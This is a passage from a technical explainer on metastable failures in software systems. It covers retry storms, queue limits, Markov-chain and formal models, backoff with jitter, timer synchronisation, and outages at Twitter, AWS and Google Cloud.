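The load peaked about 48 minutes into the record, and the request success rate began to fall. Operators started rejecting some traffic at about 83 minutes and rejected more at 106. Over the next 12 minutes, the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, yet the queue was more than 50% longer and the garbage collector was busier. The success rate was still falling, and it stayed below the service's target until the operators restarted the service.

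To check this explanation, the researchers looked at three ordinary days without a load test. Longer queues coincided with more garbage collection, even at similar load levels, and more garbage collection coincided with slower responses. These are correlations, so they also built a small Java program in which each job used a lot of memory. They stalled the program for a few seconds, then released the waiting jobs all at once. At high request rates, a short stall was enough to cause lasting overload, while at low rates the program usually recovered. The experiment shows that garbage collection can sustain an overload by itself, though other factors may have contributed to the incident at Twitter.

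Raising the Java program's memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes made it less vulnerable, because the garbage collector had more room to work and took less time away from the jobs. Nagle had found the opposite for gateways, where extra memory only holds more waiting packets.

None of this required retries, so a retry limit alone would not have prevented it. Similar incidents happened many times at Twitter, and engineers responded to whichever symptom they noticed. Some sped up the services behind this one to shorten its queue, some changed the memory settings, and some added servers. Each change weakened the loop but did not remove it. This incident never became an outage, partly because the operators noticed it in time.

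### The incident survey

To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller organisations. They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the system overloaded afterwards, and typical remedies such as load shedding (rejecting some requests so that the system can serve the rest). They found 21 cases, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The Twitter incident brings the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. By their count, at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. The latest case is from December 2021, so the survey doesn't cover later outages such as the AWS one in October 2025.

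Their table lists retries as a sustaining effect in 12 of the 21 public cases. Sustaining effects in the other cases include growing queues and failures that spread from one overloaded server to the next. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 45% of cases had more than one trigger. At Azure in July 2021, for example, engineers rushed out a faulty update on the Friday before a holiday weekend. The update used extra processor time, but nobody noticed while traffic was low. When people returned to work, the normal load was too much for the reduced capacity.

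According to the paper's text, the outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, but the table includes two shorter ones, of about 70 minutes and 10 minutes. The median of the 18 known durations is about five and a half hours.

Operators shed load in 13 of the 21 cases, which makes it the most common remedy. It works if it brings the load below C_stable, but during an outage nobody knows what that value is. Operators may have to reject traffic in several rounds, as they did at Twitter, and sometimes they have to restart servers as well. The survey probably overstates how often load shedding is the remedy, because the researchers treated it as one of the signs of a metastable failure when they chose their cases.

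Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so the survey provides little evidence of how often milder metastable failures happen. Many reports also lack detail. The researchers relied on their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible because the reports didn't clearly describe a sustaining effect. The ten-minute case doesn't fit their definition of a metastable failure, because the cluster of Apache Cassandra databases, which was running at 10% to 30% of capacity, recovered by itself once the trigger had gone. The researchers use the same case elsewhere in the paper as an example of a stable system. The survey is good evidence that metastable failures have caused long outages at many organisations, but its percentages are rough.

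In some of the reports, engineers also made the next failure worse because they had misunderstood the last one. After a retry storm at Spotify in April 2013, engineers increased the logging of failed requests to find the cause. In June another surge of traffic led to retries, and the extra logging made each retry more work for the system, which added to the overload.

AWS made a similar mistake after its SimpleDB database failed in June 2014. A power loss had led to an overload of the locking service, which the storage servers must contact regularly to remain part of the system. The servers' requests timed out, and their retries added to the overload. After several attempts, the servers took themselves out of service. The engineers concluded that the servers had stopped retrying too soon and decided to have them keep retrying, which removed the limit on w_L. In September 2015 another AWS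 database, DynamoDB, failed in much the same way. Its storage servers kept retrying requests for membership data, and the outage lasted about four and a half hours.

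## Predicting when a system can get stuck

The SimpleDB and DynamoDB outages show how much harm can result when operators discover a sustaining effect only through the failure itself. The stable-load formula is little help in finding one earlier, because it guarantees recovery only below a load that few companies can afford to stay under. Above that load, whether a system can get stuck depends on settings that the formula leaves out, such as queue length.

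### A queue limit of 150 or 35

In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, the queue limit determines whether a small server recovers from a temporary overload. The server handles 10 requests per second on average, one at a time, and clients normally send 5. Each attempt times out after 5 seconds, and clients retry up to five times. The simulation runs at the normal load for 5 minutes, at 15 requests per second for 10 minutes, and at the normal load for another 30. The server is still overloaded at the end with a queue limit of 150, but it recovers with a limit of 35.

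A long queue can keep a server overloaded after a surge because requests wait in it for longer than the clients' timeout. If the server handles 10 requests per second and clients time out after 5 seconds, a request behind 50 others waits exactly as long as the timeout, while a full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds. The server then spends its time on attempts that the clients have given up on, while the clients send the same requests again. Five new requests per second, with six attempts each, make 30 attempts per second. That is three times the server's capacity, so the queue stays full after the surge has ended.

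A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear on average, and longer than 5 seconds only about 1% of the time. The server rejects many requests during the surge but answers nearly all accepted requests in time. Goodput stays close to 10 per second, which is twice the normal load.

The longer queue has little benefit. Requests arrive at least 5 per second faster than the server can handle them, so even a queue with 150 places fills about 30 seconds into a ten-minute surge.

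### Mapping the queue and the retries

To find dangerous settings without simulating each one, the researchers describe the server by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried. Their model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which lists the system's possible states and gives a rate for each move between them. The rates depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

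They draw the states as a grid of queued requests against requests waiting to retry, with an arrow at each point showing the most likely direction of movement. When both numbers are small, the arrows lead back to an empty queue. Beyond about 40 queued requests and 30 waiting to retry, the arrows lead towards a full queue and even more retries.

The figure of 30 follows from the rates in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by largely the same group. With a 5-second timeout and five retries, each request waiting to retry re-enters the queue at an average rate of one-sixth per second. If v requests are waiting to retry, the queue gains 5 + v/6 requests per second and loses 10, so it grows only when v is above 30.

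The queue length also matters, because retries that join a short queue succeed, and the number of requests waiting to retry soon falls. At the same rates, the queue and the number waiting to retry grow together only when the queue is longer than about 50. A system with a queue of 40 can still get stuck if far more than 30 requests are waiting to retry, because the queue may pass 50 before those retries clear. The outcome therefore depends on both numbers, so there is a tipping region rather than a single critical queue length.

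### From Markov chain to stress test

The map takes only milliseconds to draw, so an engineer can try many settings, but it leaves out a lot. Isaacs and colleagues therefore check its predictions with a series of slower, more realistic methods.

| Method | Time needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Map of likely movements | Milliseconds | Shows only the main direction and hides chance |
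| Markov chain calculations | Seconds to minutes | Replaces individual timers and retry counts with averages |
| Simulation | Minutes | Ignores competition for processors and the behaviour of load balancers |
| Emulation on real servers | Hours | Each request only sleeps for a while, so none of the service's real work happens |
| Stress test of the real service | Hours or more | Covers only the settings that engineers choose to test |

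The Markov chain can be far off when retries multiply the load, which is when engineers most need accurate predictions. The simulation and the emulation agreed more closely, and both got stuck when the queue limit was 150. However, the share of requests that were retries after the surge was 20% higher in the emulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why.

Each method leaves fewer candidates for the next one to test. Thousands of Markov chain calculations can reduce the candidates to a few dozen for simulation, and the process ends with one combination of settings and load that should make the real service fail. Engineers enter that combination into their usual load-testing scripts. The researchers accept that a prediction is of little practical use to the people running a service until a stress test confirms it.

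They have used the tools on several AWS services and simulated up to three that depend on one another. Alvaro and colleagues say the models let them find and reproduce metastable effects in hours instead of weeks. Neither paper reports how many predictions the stress tests confirmed or contradicted, so the error rate on production systems is unknown.

### How long is stuck?

Alvaro and colleagues use a busier example. The server again handles 10 requests per second, but clients send 9.5, wait 9 seconds and retry three times. In a simulation, the load rises to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds. The queue fills to about 100 requests and is still full 600 seconds after the load returns to normal.

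Without retries, this would be an ordinary M/M/1 queue, and its spare capacity of half a request per second would clear 100 waiting requests in about 200 seconds. An M/M/1 queue has no metastable state because, whatever its length, it tends to shrink if requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them and grow if they arrive faster. With retries, whether the queue tends to grow or shrink depends on its current length, so the same server can settle at either a short queue or a full one.

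A full queue will still drain eventually in this model, since a long enough run of luck is certain to come, as Alvaro and colleagues prove. "Stuck" therefore has to mean stuck for a very long time compared with the system's other movements. They pick a set of resting states, D. Here it has two members: "low", with no requests queued or retrying, and "high", with both numbers at their maximum. One version of their definition calls the system metastable if

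N × (longest average time to reach D from any other state)/(shortest average time to go from one state in D to another) ≪ 1

where N is the total number of states. So the system falls into one of the resting states quickly but takes far longer to escape to the other.

These times are difficult to compute accurately near metastable settings, so the formal definition uses escape probabilities. A resting state's escape probability is the chance that the system, starting there, reaches another resting state before returning. In a metastable system, this probability must be tiny compared with the chance that the system, starting from any state outside D, reaches D before returning to its starting point. The researchers also connect the definition to the eigenvalues of the matrix of rates, which software can estimate for large models. Every such chain has an eigenvalue at zero. A system with two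 metastable states has a second eigenvalue close to zero, and the reciprocal of that eigenvalue is roughly the average escape time.

The paper gives several critical queue lengths for this example, and they don't all measure the same thing:

- About 100 is the introduction's reading of the map. It is the current queue length at which the average wait exceeds the timeout and retries begin to take over.
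- About 65 is a later reading of the same map, described as the point where many requests time out and the arrows turn towards longer queues.
- About 75 is a queue limit, meaning the most requests the server will hold. Above it, the calculated time to recover from a full queue rises sharply.

A later experiment puts the critical queue limit at about 90 requests. Different settings could explain the gap between 75 and 90, because the researchers adjusted the model's arrival rate and timeout to match their simulator, changing the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds. The published rates imply that the queue and the retries are both in balance at about 75 requests with the original settings and about 90 with the adjusted ones. If the queue limit is below that point, the server rejects requests before the queue can reach the dangerous region. These numbers are too rough to use as limits in a real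 service without testing.

Alvaro and colleagues also tried throttling, or letting in fewer requests. When they cut the arrival rate from 9.5 to 8 per second after the surge, the server recovered quickly in both the Markov chain and the simulation. The simulation is better evidence because the chain's limits partly guaranteed recovery. At 8 arrivals per second, the chain's queue can't keep growing unless more than 24 requests are waiting to retry, and the researchers allowed at most 20.

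Such a small cut works because this queue is short. The last request in a queue of 100 waits about 10 seconds, only just longer than the timeout. The database in Bronson and colleagues' example had 2,800 queries waiting, and it could not recover until its users cut the number of queries they sent by almost half.

A system can also get stuck at low load. In a two-server model inspired by an industrial service, requests arrive at 0.5 per second and the second server can handle 2.8 per second, so it normally uses only 18% of its capacity. The first server has 32 threads, and each one waits while the second server works on its request. If all 32 are waiting, the second server needs about 11 seconds to process their requests, but the timeout is 5 seconds. According to the model, it takes about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, for the system's behaviour to stop depending on the state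 it started in.

### Parts that stabilise alone but not together

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to describing all these failures as self-sustaining overload. They see overload as a symptom that some failures lack, and give the example of a gaming platform where the number of active servers kept oscillating instead. They attribute the failures to how components are combined. Each component has a way to recover from a disturbance, but what it does to recover can disturb another component.

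They call a circle of such interactions a metastable fault. Whether the fault becomes a metastable failure depends on scheduling, by which they mean everything that determines the order of events, including queues, timers and the operating system.

The main example is a retry storm in which time passes in steps. A server can process 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones. A second program, the retrier, represents all the clients. It resends each unanswered request every four steps, without limit, and accepts answers however late they arrive.

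Whether each program stabilises depends on the other. The server clears its backlog if fewer than 35 requests, including retries, arrive per step. The retrier clears its list of unanswered requests if answers to them arrive faster than new requests. The paper sets the limit for that list at (35 − 30) × 4 = 20, because 20 requests, each retried every four steps, add 5 requests per step, which is all the server's spare capacity.

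After a long surge, neither condition holds. Once requests wait longer than four steps, each one enters the queue at least twice, so at least 60 arrive per step. The server takes them in order of arrival and wastes much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered. So fewer requests get their first answer, and the retrier sends more copies.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose putting original requests and retries in separate queues and serving the originals first. The backlog of originals then shrinks by at least 5 per step, since 30 arrive and the server can process 35. Once that backlog is gone, every request has been answered and the retrier has nothing to resend, so the server can use its spare capacity to process the remaining retries. Because retries can no longer delay originals, the originals are effectively in an ordinary queue, the kind in which Alvaro and colleagues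 found no metastable state.

This requires a way to tell retries from originals, such as a label that the client adds. Sorting them must also take much less work than answering them. Google warns that rejecting a request sometimes takes nearly as much work as answering it. If sorting does too, a flood of retries could still use up the server's capacity.

The paper also claims that exponential backoff would eliminate the failure. That seems right if the retrier lengthens its timeout for all requests, including new ones. But separate clients usually start each new request with a short timeout. If that first timeout were still four steps, every request in a long queue would arrive at least twice, and 60 requests per step is too many. Brooker found the same weakness in backoff when there are many separate users.

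### What the proofs guarantee

The theory gives each component a number, called its potential, that measures how far the component is from a good state. The potential is zero in a good state, and the component's own actions must never increase it. For the server, the potential is the number of queued requests above 35. For the retrier, it is the number of unanswered requests above 20.

An action is destabilising if, even in normal outside conditions, it can increase another component's potential or fail to reduce that potential when it is above zero. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each has a destabilising action that affects the next. The retrier and the server form such a cycle because the retrier can add to the server's queue by sending copies, and the server can fail to shorten the retrier's list by answering the wrong requests.

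Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure can't happen without a metastable fault. If engineers check every pair of connected components and find that none allows the cycle behind this fault, the modelled system will always recover. A system with the fault won't necessarily fail, though. The server that handles original requests before retries has the fault because the cycle is still possible, but its scheduling should prevent the failure.

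The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each component has a suitable potential and recovers if the components that feed it have recovered.
- Every component keeps acting, and at every step at least one of the components that feed it acts too.
- Actions taken at the same moment have the same result as if they had happened one after another.
- Outside conditions return to normal after the shock and stay normal.

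The proof also seems to have a small gap. It relies on the claim that a potential which keeps falling must reach zero. This is true for whole numbers of requests, but a quantity such as temperature could fall by smaller and smaller amounts and never reach zero. Requiring a minimum size for each decrease would fix this.

The paper outlines a second kind of proof, which aims to show that a system with a fault still recovers. The designer first specifies what a shock can do, such as crash some servers for a limited time. The designer then shows that, from any state such a shock can leave behind, the total potential never rises and sometimes falls, and that destabilising actions don't resume after recovery. One such proof covers every fault that the specified shock could trigger, including unidentified ones.

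Such a proof is possible only if the system delays destabilising actions until the stabilising ones have worked, and can cancel delayed actions that are no longer needed. Farahbakhsh and colleagues give the proof for a redesigned cluster manager, the program that decides which servers are active. They assume that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are running. For the retry storm, they give only the informal argument for serving original requests before retries.

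In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) present an earlier, more mechanical model from the same group, which reduces a system to units of work that flow between queues. They prove that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle, but note that a cycle isn't sufficient, because a plain queue has one and never gets stuck. To find metastable states, they run two copies of the model, one from a normal start and one from the state being tested. The state is metastable if some endless series of inputs can keep the outputs of the two copies different.

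In the small retry example, the server handles three requests per round and sends out copies when more than four are waiting. It recovers from a surge of eight requests, but after a surge of ten it produces three new copies every round for ever, even if no further requests arrive. The copying never ends in the model because the model doesn't track individual requests, so it can't record that one has been answered. The search is exhaustive but practical only for tiny models. Even this one, with at most 176 states, has about 31,000 pairs of states to compare.

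### Using the two approaches on a production system

The AWS tools are the better choice when engineers already suspect a particular loop, because the tools can estimate the load and queue limit at which a service becomes vulnerable, how long it would take to recover, and how much throttling would help. The proofs about potentials give none of these numbers. A service whose clients retry will usually contain a fault as Farahbakhsh and colleagues define it, so finding one doesn't show whether the service has an urgent problem.

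The search for cycles can cover problems that a model of queues and retries would miss, including oscillations and interactions that involve no network requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier report of one such problem that began with an air-conditioning failure. A processor overheated, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A check of the connections between these programs could find this cycle, but only if the model included temperature.

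Farahbakhsh and colleagues also criticise Markov chains for having no memory. The criticism is fair for the two-number chain, which records how many requests are in the queue but not their order. It therefore can't distinguish a server that handles original requests before retries from one that doesn't. The criticism applies less to the AWS tools as a whole, because the simulator follows individual requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' own tool, Nyx, produces similar maps, but from simulated runs.

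Both approaches depend on people to build an accurate model. Isaacs and colleagues say that memory use and garbage collection, which sustained the overload at Twitter, can be arbitrarily complex to model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have applied their method to models of three past incidents, not to production code, and they call it a modest first step. A team could use their check to list the possible loops, use the AWS tools to estimate which ones are dangerous at expected loads, and then confirm the worst with a stress test.

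## How independent machines fall into step

Simple queueing models assume that requests arrive independently. If clients act together, they can overload a service even when the average load is well within its capacity. A server that can handle 200 requests per second copes easily with a steady 100 per second, but if the same traffic arrives as a burst of 1,000 every ten seconds, the last request in each burst waits five seconds. Engineers call it a thundering herd when many clients make the same request at nearly the same moment.

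Clients can synchronise because a single event starts them all at once, or because they gradually shift one another's timers into alignment without any outside event. After a common event, a single random delay is enough to scatter them. Clients that shift one another's timers will synchronise again, so they need new random delays every round.

### Events that start everyone at once

The simplest common event is a time on the clock. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) cites measurements of network traffic that peaked on the hour and half-hour, partly because people had set their computers to fetch the latest weather map every hour. Quotas can have the same effect. If a service allows each customer a fixed number of calls per hour, every program that has used up its allowance may be waiting to call again when the next hour begins.

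A recovering server can also synchronise its clients. In an early version of the Sprite operating system, each client checked with the file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many clients started recovering at the same time and then timed out together, which delayed the recovery considerably. Expired leases had a similar effect on servers at AWS in October 2025. AI agents built on the same model may also respond to an event in the same way.

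In a cache stampede, clients fall into step when a popular cached item expires. antirez's *Cache Stampede Prevention* gives the example of an item that clients read 10,000 times per second. If the database needs 0.2 seconds to produce a new copy, about 2,000 requests miss the cache in that time, and each triggers the same database query. These queries slow the database, so the new copy takes longer to produce and even more requests miss the cache.

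One remedy is to merge identical requests, which is known as request coalescing. The first request to find the item missing goes to the database and the others wait for its answer, so the database receives one query instead of 2,000. But if that query hangs, all the waiting requests hang too, so the cache needs a timeout after which another request can try. Merging also works only among requests that pass through the same place. If 50 cache servers each merge their own requests, the database still receives 50 queries, though it can probably manage that many.

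Cloudflare's *Sometimes I cache* describes locking and random early refreshing as remedies. With early refreshing, each request that arrives shortly before an item expires has a small chance of fetching a new copy. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 during the last ten seconds, an item with 10,000 reads per second is refreshed about one second into that period on average, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of expiring without a refresh. An item with one read per second will usually expire before it is refreshed, but only one request is likely to arrive while it is missing. The servers don't have to coordinate or track how popular each item is.

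### Timers that pull one another together

Routers, formerly called gateways, connect networks and need up-to-date information about which destinations they can reach. Under several older protocols, each router sends this information to its neighbours at regular intervals. On the local network at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, each router sent its message every 120 seconds on its own timer. In 1988 Floyd and Jacobson noticed that, within hours of a restart, the routers were all sending at the same time.

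To explain this, they built a model in which a router takes 0.11 seconds to prepare and send its message. If another router's message arrives in the meantime, the router spends a further 0.11 seconds processing it. The router resets its timer only after it has finished this work, setting it to 121 seconds plus or minus a small random amount.

Suppose router A's timer runs out at noon and router B's runs out 0.05 seconds later. A is still working on its own message when B's arrives, and B is still processing A's message when its own timer runs out. Both routers therefore finish handling the two messages 0.22 seconds after noon. They then reset their timers at the same instant, which removes the 0.05-second gap. They stay together as long as their timers run out within 0.11 seconds of each other in every round.

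The pair is now slower than a router on its own, because each member handles two messages before resetting its timer. In a cluster of i routers, each handles i messages. If T_c is the processing time and the random part of the timer is up to T_r either way, the cluster falls behind a lone router in each round by an average of

(i − 1)T_c − T_r(i − 1)/(i + 1)

The first term is the extra processing. The second reduces the delay slightly, because the earliest timer in the cluster starts the work for all its routers. With T_r at 0.1 seconds, a pair falls behind by about 0.08 seconds per round and a cluster of ten by about 0.91. The cluster therefore runs into routers that send a little later than it does, and absorbs them. As it grows, it falls further behind each round, so it reaches the next router sooner. At 0.91 seconds per round, a cluster of ten would take about four and a half hours to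 move through the whole 121-second cycle.

Randomness also breaks clusters up. A router leaves its cluster if its timer expires more than T_c before any other timer in the cluster, because it can then finish and reset its timer before the next message arrives. In a cluster of i routers, the chance of this is (1 − T_c/(2T_r))^i per round. The table applies the formula to a processing time of 0.11 seconds.

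| Random part of the timer | Chance per round that a pair splits | Chance per round that a cluster of 20 loses a router |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 s | 20% | 1 in 8.6 million |
| ±0.3 s | 67% | 1 in 57 |
| ±1.1 s | 90% | 36% |

With ±0.1 seconds of random variation in the timers, pairs often split, but a cluster of 20 would lose a router only about once in 33 years. Large clusters grow faster than small ones and lose members less often, which is why the change is abrupt. Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with these settings for just over a day. In one run, all 20 ended up in step. In another, which differed only in its random numbers, clusters of up to five formed but always broke up again.

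They then used a Markov chain to estimate how much of the time a network would spend in step. The estimate switches from almost never to almost always at about 9 routers when the random part is ±0.11 seconds, and at about 22 when it is ±0.3 seconds. Adding one router can therefore bring the whole network into step, and a test on a small network may not reveal the problem.

These thresholds are rough. The chain's average times were two or three times longer than those in the simulations, and the processing time of 0.11 seconds was an estimate. The model also assumes that every router receives messages from every other. If several routers connect only to a central one, the central router has more messages to process than the rest, and the difference in their cycles should soon separate them.

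The evidence of harm on real networks is indirect. In 1992 the researchers sent test packets from Berkeley to MIT about once a second and lost at least 3% of them at any time of day. The losses came every 90 seconds, because routers on a New England network stopped forwarding packets while they processed large routing updates. Nobody established whether those updates were synchronised.

Floyd and Jacobson found that randomising part of each timer interval breaks up clusters quickly across a wide range of settings, if the random part is at least ten times as long as a router takes to process a message. Choosing each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average should prevent clusters altogether. They calculated that timers at the research centre Xerox PARC, where routers took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, would need at least a second of randomness.

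A router could instead reset its timer as soon as it expires, before doing any work. Other routers' messages would then no longer affect the timer. But if a power cut restarted all the routers together, nothing would break their synchronisation.

### Exponential backoff and jitter

Random delays have been part of network design since the 1970s. Metcalfe and Boggs, in *Ethernet*, described a network in which many computers share one cable with no central control. If two computers transmit at once, their packets collide and both have to try again. If both waited the same amount of time, their packets would collide again, so each chooses a random wait. *Packet-Voice Communication on an Ethernet Local Computer Network* explains that the average wait doubles each time the same packet collides.

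A computer on the cable has no way to count the others trying to send, but repeated collisions suggest there are many. Doubling the average wait spreads the attempts over a longer period until there is room for them. Simon Lam had already studied a more general rule, in which the wait depends on the number of collisions so far. He reports on his University of Texas at Austin page that a steep enough increase prevented the channel from jamming during temporary overloads. The drawback is that an unlucky packet can wait a very long time even on a quiet network.

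Ethernet's backoff rule combines a growing delay with a random one. Software that doubles a fixed delay after each failure leaves out the randomness. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that clients using such software may all back off together and retry in clusters.

Suppose 1,000 clients' requests fail at the same moment, and each client retries exactly 10 seconds later. The server can handle 200 requests per second and has no other traffic, and each client waits one second for an answer. All 1,000 retries arrive at once, so 200 clients get an answer in time and 800 time out. If the clients instead spread their retries evenly over 10 seconds, 100 arrive per second, half the server's capacity, and all 1,000 succeed.

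Doubling the delay without jitter moves the spike but doesn't flatten it:

| Seconds after the first failure | Delay before this retry | Requests arriving together | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 s | 1,000 | 200 |
| 31 | 20 s | 800 | 200 |
| 72 | 40 s | 600 | 200 |
| 153 | 80 s | 400 | 200 |
| 314 | 160 s | 200 | 200 |

Each spike is smaller than the one before only because some clients have succeeded and stopped retrying. The last clients get their answers more than five minutes after the first failure, although the server has been busy for only 15 seconds.

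Real clients can't coordinate to spread themselves evenly, but they can come close if each waits a random time between 0 and 10 seconds. Arrivals would then average 100 per second and rarely exceed 130 in any one second.

*Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) simulates several ways of choosing the delay before a retry. The simulated clients compete to update the same database record, and a client has to start again if another changes the record first. "Full jitter" picks a random delay between zero and the current backoff limit. "Equal jitter" waits for half the limit, plus a random delay of up to the other half. "Decorrelated jitter" picks a random delay between the starting value and three times the previous delay, up to a cap.

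Backoff without jitter did worst in his simulations, and full jitter needed the fewest calls. Compared with full jitter, decorrelated jitter finished slightly sooner but made more calls, while equal jitter made slightly more calls and took much longer. In the example with 1,000 clients, equal jitter would leave the server idle for five seconds and then send it 200 requests per second, its entire capacity.

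Jitter doesn't reduce the number of retries, so clients have to spread them over a period at least as long as the number of retries divided by the server's spare capacity. If ordinary traffic left the server above with capacity for only 50 extra requests per second, 1,000 retries would need at least 20 seconds, and spreading them over 10 seconds would still build a queue. Clients usually don't know how many others are retrying or how much spare capacity the server has. Doubling the upper limit of the random delay after each failure lets them find a long enough period by trial.

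In a 2023 update to his article, Brooker writes that most of AWS's software development kits now support backoff with jitter. The technique was rare in the Python projects that Mehan and Saluja surveyed.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Even Google had left randomised backoff out of Service Control, one of its most important systems. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's programming interfaces has permission and is within its quota. It runs separately in every region and reads its policies from a regional copy of the Spanner database. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces the incident report in which Google explained how Service Control failed worldwide.

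On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it one region at a time so that a fault would show up before it spread, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policy existed yet, so the code didn't run in any region. It couldn't handle missing data, and it had no feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn it on gradually. It did have a "red button" for switching the check off.

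At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it around the world within seconds, because Google manages quotas globally. In each region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use a missing value and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first.

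In some larger regions, including us-central1, the restarting copies of Service Control all went to the Spanner database at once and overloaded it. Google acknowledges that the copies lacked randomised exponential backoff. Engineers limited how fast new copies could start and moved some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, much longer than finding and disabling the faulty check. Google gives no figures for the load on the database, so it is unclear whether this was a metastable failure or just a very large burst of restarts.

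The outage also took down the system Google uses to report outages. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. The *Incident Review* from GitLab, an affected customer, records the notice at 18:49 UTC, 43 minutes after GitLab's own alerts. Some customers had no alerts of their own because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

Published accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. A preliminary report by Google (2025) says it lasted three hours and ended at 13:49 Pacific time. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* cites an end time of 18:18 from Google's report. The later time probably includes products that were still clearing backlogs. External measurements in ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) show most of the disruption ending by 13:40.

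Google promised to check all its systems for randomised backoff, to spread global data changes gradually, and to let Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, the software engineer Hochstein (2025) asks what new problems gradual changes might cause, since regions would hold different data for a while. He also doubts that the missing backoff would have been easy to find in advance. A system behaves differently during recovery, and engineers rarely get to test it in that state.

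## How failure spreads from one service to another

When Google's Service Control crashed in June 2025, many other Google products failed too. Nothing was wrong with their own servers, but each request needed Service Control's approval. Relying on the same service is only one way for failure to spread. There are four main routes:

- Shifted load: some servers fail and their work moves to the survivors, which then become overloaded.
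- Shared dependency: several services stop working because they all rely on one that has failed.
- False signals: automatic repair software mistakes healthy machines for broken ones and takes them out of service.
- Blocked recovery: engineers or repair software can't fix a fault because their tools rely on something that has failed.

Most of the evidence comes from companies' own reports on their worst outages. AWS, for example, publishes a summary only when an event broadly affects customers, and its list has 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025. Because these reports cover only the worst outages, we can't use them to estimate how often failure spreads by each route.

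### Shifted load

Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity, so together they do the work of 8.5 fully busy servers. If two fail and the other eight take over their work, each of the eight has a load of 8.5/8 = 106% of its capacity. If the overload crashes one of them, the load on each of the remaining seven rises to 121%. Another crash raises it to 142% on the remaining six, and the failures can continue until all ten servers are down.

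A group of N servers, each using a share u of its capacity, can absorb the loss of k servers only if u is below 1 − k/N. For ten servers that might lose two, the limit is 80%, and delays climb well before that point. In an example from Google, each cluster of servers breaks at 5,000 requests per second and the peak load is 19,000. Four clusters are enough if none fail, but Google would run six so that any two can fail. At peak load, the remaining four would be at 95% of their breaking point.

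Crashes can also sustain a failure. In another of Google's examples, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests per second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 doesn't help, because most of the servers are restarting at any given moment and each one that comes back receives more requests than it can handle. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

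### Shared dependencies

A service can fail almost completely when a small part of something it relies on fails. Google describes a group of frontend servers with 1,000 threads in total that receive 1,000 requests per second. Each request takes 0.1 seconds, so about 100 threads are busy. Then part of a database becomes unavailable, and 5% of requests, or 50 per second, never get an answer. If the frontend waits 100 seconds before giving up, those requests alone need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads. The frontend runs out of threads, and about 80% of all requests fail, including most of those that didn't need the faulty part of the database. With a timeout of one second, the stuck requests would occupy only 50 threads.

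The dependency doesn't have to be important either. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes an outage of Kinesis, a service that carries data streams for many other AWS services. Each Kinesis frontend server kept one thread open for every other frontend server. When engineers added a few servers, all of the frontend servers exceeded the operating system's limit on threads.

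Cognito, which lets people log in to applications, used Kinesis only to collect statistics about its own use. To handle short interruptions, Cognito's servers were designed to store the data locally until Kinesis returned. This outage lasted longer than the storage could cover, and a hidden bug then made the servers wait for Kinesis instead of answering users. Lambda, which runs customers' programs, sent measurements to a monitoring service that relied on Kinesis. During the outage, unsent measurements piled up until Lambda's machines ran short of memory.

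The first Kinesis alarms came at 5:15 a.m., Lambda's errors began an hour later, and at about 7 a.m. Cognito's errors rose sharply. A test that switched off Kinesis for half an hour might therefore have shown no problem in Lambda or Cognito.

### False signals

Automatic repair depends on health checks, which are regular messages to or from each machine. If a message is missing or late, the software usually treats the machine as failed, although the fault may be in the network or the checking system. An overloaded server can also answer late. If the software removes it, its load moves to the other servers, which may then start answering late too.

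Late messages caused another Kinesis outage four years later, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* (2024). Kinesis divides its machines into groups called cells, and in some cells a management program assigns pieces of work to each machine. One cell had a very large number of tiny pieces. The program balanced them by how much data they carried, so a few machines received a huge number of them.

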